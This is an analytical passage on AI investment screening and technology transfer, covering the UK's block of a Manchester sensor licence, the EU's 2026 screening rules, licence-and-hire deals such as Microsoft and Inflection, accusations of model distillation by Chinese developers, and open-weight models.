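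SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7 are camera sensors in which each pixel has its own small processor. The chip can find an edge or follow a moving object and send out only the result, while an ordinary digital camera sends every image to a separate computer for analysis. This saves time and power, which helps small robots and drones steer themselves.

The case went through four steps:

1. The university and the company agreed a licence. It would have let the company use the technology to develop, make and sell products, as the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) records.
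2. The parties told the government voluntarily. Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) explains that they had no duty to do so, because the deal involved an asset and not a company.
3. The government treated the licence as the acquisition of an asset, since it gave the company the right to use the university's intellectual property.
4. Kwarteng found that the technology had both civilian and military uses and could help to build "defence or technological capabilities" that might threaten Britain. Bray, in *Britain blocks Chinese company's deal*, quotes the order's view that the risk would arise when the intellectual property changed hands.

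Conditions would have been hard to enforce because once a company in Beijing has the designs, British inspectors cannot easily check whether it uses them for animation or for drones.

The order protected a particular technology, much as an export control would. Blocking a takeover protects the capacity to develop technology, but the university would have kept its researchers, laboratory and future inventions even without the order. The researchers had published papers on how the sensors worked, so the company lost only the detailed designs and the legal right to make products from them.

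The public evidence of danger was thin. The order was based on what the technology could do and contained no accusation that the company worked for the Chinese armed forces. British ministers blocked a Chinese licence for one type of sensor eight years after Google bought the whole DeepMind laboratory without a security review. The law had changed in between, but the buyer's nationality probably mattered more, since ministers have never blocked an American purchase under the Act.

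### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's revised screening regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026. It applies only from 17 January 2028, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Revised EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026). Until then, member states follow their existing laws and the EU's weaker 2019 regulation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) will require every member state to approve certain foreign investments before they close. For AI the duty covers companies that research or develop technology for:

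- general-purpose AI models, or systems based on them, that are suitable for space or defence applications
- general-purpose models "with systemic risk", or systems based on them.

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The same threshold triggers an American ban on investment in Chinese AI. The European rule also covers systems built on such models, so it could apply to an agent company like Manus.

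The DeepMind of 2014 would probably fall outside the compulsory part of the EU's screening rules, because a program that plays video games is not a general-purpose model. A small robotics company like Lintel might also fall outside it. Member states can screen more than the minimum, but the EU's list is based on the AI of the 2020s and may not cover what the next important laboratory works on.

The regulation covers investors from all countries outside the EU, including the United States and Britain, and bars screening rules from discriminating between them. Reviewers must still consider facts about the investor, such as whether it is likely to pursue a foreign government's policy or must share information with intelligence services without proper oversight. These tests will affect Chinese and Russian buyers most. But reviewers must also consider whether a deal would make critical technologies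 less available, and an American purchase could fail that test.

A government may block a deal only if no other measure would adequately address the risk. The European Commission can give an opinion, but the country where the target company is based decides. A country that badly wants the investment could therefore approve a sale that worries its neighbours.

The regulation would not cover a case like Manchester's. It applies to investments that give a foreign investor effective participation in managing or controlling a company, and a licence usually does not give that.

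### Allied buyers in Europe

European governments have sometimes resisted American buyers, mostly for defence reasons. France stopped Teledyne from buying Photonis, a maker of night-vision equipment, in 2020. In 2023 it blocked an American takeover that included Segault, which makes valves for French nuclear submarines.

The closest British case was the American company Nvidia's plan to buy Arm, a chip designer in Cambridge. Ministers ordered a national security review of the deal in 2021, and Nvidia gave up the following year, mainly because competition authorities objected. Arm already belonged to SoftBank, a Japanese company, so the sale would have moved it from one ally's company to another's. That suggests ministers were concerned about who would control a technology on which much of the industry depends, as well as about rival countries.

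No European government appears to have publicly blocked a company from an allied country from buying an AI developer. In 2024 the American chip company AMD bought Silo AI, a Finnish developer with about 300 specialists, for roughly $665 million. Finland had other AI companies, and Silo AI did not lead the world in any field. France would have more reason to block an American bid for Mistral, a French company that trains its own large models, because it would be hard to replace.

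## How AI capability moves without the purchase of a company

If a government stopped a foreign company from buying Mistral, the company could still recruit Mistral's researchers, train a model on the answers from Mistral's models, or download Mistral's published weights. Critics therefore doubt that ownership controls achieve much. Downloading weights and training on answers mostly transfer what existing models can do, while recruiting a whole team can transfer the capacity to build new ones.

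### Licence-and-hire deals

In a licence-and-hire deal, a company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the start-up. The best-documented case is Microsoft's deal of March 2024 with Inflection, an American start-up that had its own language models and a chatbot called Pi. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, ran it. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated, and the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the arrangements:

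1. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, so Inflection could still use it and license it to others.
2. In return for another payment, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims against Microsoft over the hiring.
3. Microsoft offered jobs to the staff individually, and almost all of them accepted. Suleyman became head of Microsoft's consumer AI division.
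4. Microsoft extended Inflection's credit and agreed to have some of the departed engineers help it for a transition period.

Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted all of Inflection, because it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another brand. It needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection's shareholders got money and its staff got jobs at Microsoft, much as in a takeover.

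Two later deals were larger. In August 2024 Google hired the founders of Character.AI, a chatbot company. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had helped invent the transformer at Google before leaving in 2021. In December 2025 Nvidia made a similar deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the sum for Character.AI, and CNBC reported the sum for Groq. The CMA withheld the sums for Inflection, but MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* gives a total.

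| Deal | Reported sum | Who moved | What stayed behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | $650 million | Almost all the staff | Pi, the models and a planned service for businesses |
| Google and Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | The chatbot, its users and most of the staff |
| Nvidia and Groq | $20 billion | The founder, the president and, according to Axios, about 90% of the staff | A cloud service and a new chief executive |

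Groq's investors had valued the company at $6.9 billion three months earlier. If CNBC's figure is right, Nvidia paid nearly three times that for a licence and a team.

### A team as a business

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common control, and it defines an enterprise as all or part of a business's activities. Buying "bare assets", such as a few machines, does not count. Microsoft argued that it had only recruited people in a free labour market, because each job offer was separate, some staff went elsewhere, and Inflection kept its products.

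The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately, because the team arrived with projects, shared know-how and established ways of working, and continued its plans for consumer AI at Microsoft. In the CMA's view, acquiring the core team and its know-how would have made the deal a merger even without the licence. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had not previously considered a hiring deal of this kind.

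The CMA's reasoning is close to the argument about development capacity. The CMA found that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete, so intellectual property is unlikely to stay valuable without a team that can keep developing the products. As a competition authority, the CMA had no obvious reason to favour that argument, and it could test the argument against the two companies' internal documents.

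The CMA still approved the deal. Pi attracted at most 5 percent of British visits to chatbot websites, and rivals could easily copy its features.

### If the hirer is foreign

Inflection's staff moved from one American company to another, so the deal raised no question of foreign control. Suppose instead that Vasa licensed Lintel's code and hired 38 of its 40 staff.

No public case shows whether CFIUS could review this. The committee could argue that Vasa had in substance taken over an American business. The regulations treat employees and know-how as important parts of a business, and the 2018 law also covers arrangements designed to evade review. Vasa would reply that it had bought no shares, held only a non-exclusive licence and left Lintel free to carry on. The committee's case would be stronger if the two companies had negotiated a package like Microsoft's. If Vasa simply advertised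 well-paid jobs and Lintel's engineers resigned to take them, it is hard to see what transaction the committee could review.

British security law does not treat employees as assets, but ministers treated the University of Manchester's licence as one when they blocked it. If Lintel were British, ministers could therefore stop it from licensing its code to Vasa, but its engineers could still join Vasa. The engineers would be less useful without the licence, because Lintel could sue if they used its trade secrets.

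China's review rules cover purchases of assets and investments "through other means", and the Manus order suggests that officials would apply them whatever a deal's legal form. Officials might not need the review, since China's export and exit rules can apply to the engineers themselves. China is better equipped than the United States to stop a foreign company from hiring away a team, but its engineers have much less freedom to change jobs.

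### The distillation dispute

Developers routinely distil their own models by training a smaller, cheaper model on the answers of a large one. Leading American companies forbid competitors from distilling their models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose. By September, it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). The table combines Anthropic's largest counts from the two reports.

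| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Before late February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

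American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September. They called distillation the "critical core" of how those companies develop models (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). OpenAI separately accused Moonshot at the end of the month (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

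China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that distillation was common across the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. Anthropic later named SenseTime among the companies it accused.

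Anthropic's counts are reasonable evidence that large-scale distillation took place, because Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service and other American developers have reported similar campaigns. However, outsiders cannot check the counts, and Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips for China. The counts also do not measure how much distillation improved the Chinese models.

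Moonshot may well have learned from Claude, but probably not much from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best generally available model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a week Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to a lack of evidence. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected K3 (Lambert, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot's requests during one ten-day period went overwhelmingly to Claude Opus, a less capable model.

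### What a student model learns

The best public measurements of distillation come from DeepSeek, which used answers from its own R1 model to train smaller models that Alibaba had released. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Weights active at a time | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
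| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The large student came within ten points of R1, its teacher, on both tests, while the smallest scored less than half as much. A company with too few chips to train and run a large model can therefore copy only part of a large teacher's abilities. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their makers had in mind than on other work.

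The amount of text required is modest. Epoch AI puts it at around 4 billion tokens for R1. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. It describes this as enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges at the time as too few to matter. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

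Training a student model on more text from a teacher model does not always improve it. Researchers have found that some strong teacher models make a student model worse, and much of the work is choosing the questions and filtering the answers.

Reinforcement learning also limits what a developer can copy from another model. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the successful approaches become more likely. The model has to produce the attempts itself, which takes a lot of compute, and another model's answers can't replace them. Lambert argues that distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field and needs good examples to start from.

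Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, likewise expects that Chinese developers would not slow down much if they lost access to American models. Anthropic, by contrast, reports that in its own experiments distillation brought a significant improvement with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. These views are partly compatible, because distillation can bring a large, quick gain in a skill such as coding and still account for a small part of a developer's overall work.

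In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI guesses, from evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation lets a company reach similar abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic said in October, according to EconoTimes, that early results showed new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 percent. If Chinese models keep improving at the same pace through 2027, distillation from Claude was probably not essential to their progress. That evidence would still be imperfect, because Chinese developers can also learn from other companies' models and from one another's.

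### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it, without the access to someone else's service that distillation requires. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or about eight points, since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier calculated a lag of three months.

The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, so the private results are probably a better guide to how models perform on new tasks. None of these comparisons includes the models that American developers keep for their own use.

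Many users don't need the best model. Moonshot priced Kimi K3 well below the American models it competes with, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* notes that Western companies are already building applications on Chinese open models.

A customer outside China that uses a Chinese developer's AI model depends on a foreign supplier. Such dependence is one of the older grounds for blocking a takeover, but here there is no takeover to block. The dependence is weaker than with an online service, because the developer can't switch off a model that the customer runs on its own computers.

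American developers learn from the Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital reports that the American laboratory Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. Moonshot's terms allowed this, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would have forbidden the same use of their models.

Downloading a model gives the user more than distilling one does, because the user can alter the downloaded model and run it without permission. But Moonshot still decides what its next model will be and whether to release it. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of keeping more of its models closed. If a developer stopped releasing its new models, a company that had built its product on the earlier ones would have to find another supplier or learn to train models itself.

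### Are ownership controls pointless?

Blocking the sale of an American AI developer might seem to achieve very little if a rival can match the developer's model within three or four months without buying a company. Controls on such sales would still reduce the value of start-ups and discourage foreign investors.

Defenders of ownership controls reply that distillation and open weights give a rival only the abilities of existing models, and that the rival has to acquire them again with each new generation. Someone who bought the developer would own the next generation from the start. This argument depends on a real difference between having a good model and being able to make one.

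Inflection's deal with Microsoft offers a rough test of whether AI capability moves with people. Inflection kept Pi, its models and its intellectual property, but nearly everyone who had made them left. Five months later, Inflection announced limits on free use of Pi and was concentrating on business customers, while its former team was building consumer products at Microsoft. This is what we would expect if capability moved with the team, but Inflection had struggled to attract users before the deal and might have given up on consumers anyway. Character.AI fits the pattern too, since after its founders left it said it would make more use of other companies' models.

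The lag itself is weaker evidence. Chinese developers have used American models' answers and still remain behind, which could mean that copying can't replace the ability to develop new models, or that the developers have too few chips. Epoch AI favours the second explanation. A Chinese company that bought an American developer might still have too few chips, because American export rules limit what a Chinese-owned company can use abroad.

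Chinese developers have advanced far without buying American ones, which is the strongest evidence against the reply. DeepSeek trained R1 with an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations, perhaps a tenth of what OpenAI used for o1, though Epoch AI calls its figure for o1 speculative. DeepSeek also devised new training and design methods. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, which Moonshot selected itself. An independent ranking by Artificial Analysis supports the general picture, placing K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

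These results show that China already has a lot of development capacity, so it has much to lose if an American company buys Moonshot or DeepSeek.

The line between a model's abilities and the capacity to develop models is also becoming less clear. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build the practice environments in which it trains its models and to research new model designs. Z.ai used Claude to write training tasks and grade answers. Engineers used to do this work, so access to a good enough model now gives a company some development capacity. The distinction will weaken further as models take over more AI research. However, a leading developer can still cut off outsiders' access, and it can use its best model for its own research before anyone else has it.

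Defenders of ownership controls have no such reply to licence-and-hire deals, which move people as well as abilities. These deals may even move people more effectively than takeovers do. In Kim's study of American start-ups, acquired workers left much faster than ordinary recruits, probably because they had not chosen their new employer. Everyone who moved from Inflection to Microsoft under such a deal had chosen to accept a job offer.

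A government that wanted to close this gap completely would have to control who may hire its engineers. A narrower rule could use the CMA's test and cover only deals in which a foreign company pays for a start-up's technology and hires most of its team. This rule would have covered the Inflection deal if the hiring company had been foreign. A foreign company could still hire the same people one at a time, but it would not get a licence to use their old employer's technology, and it might not get the colleagues who knew how the rest of it worked.
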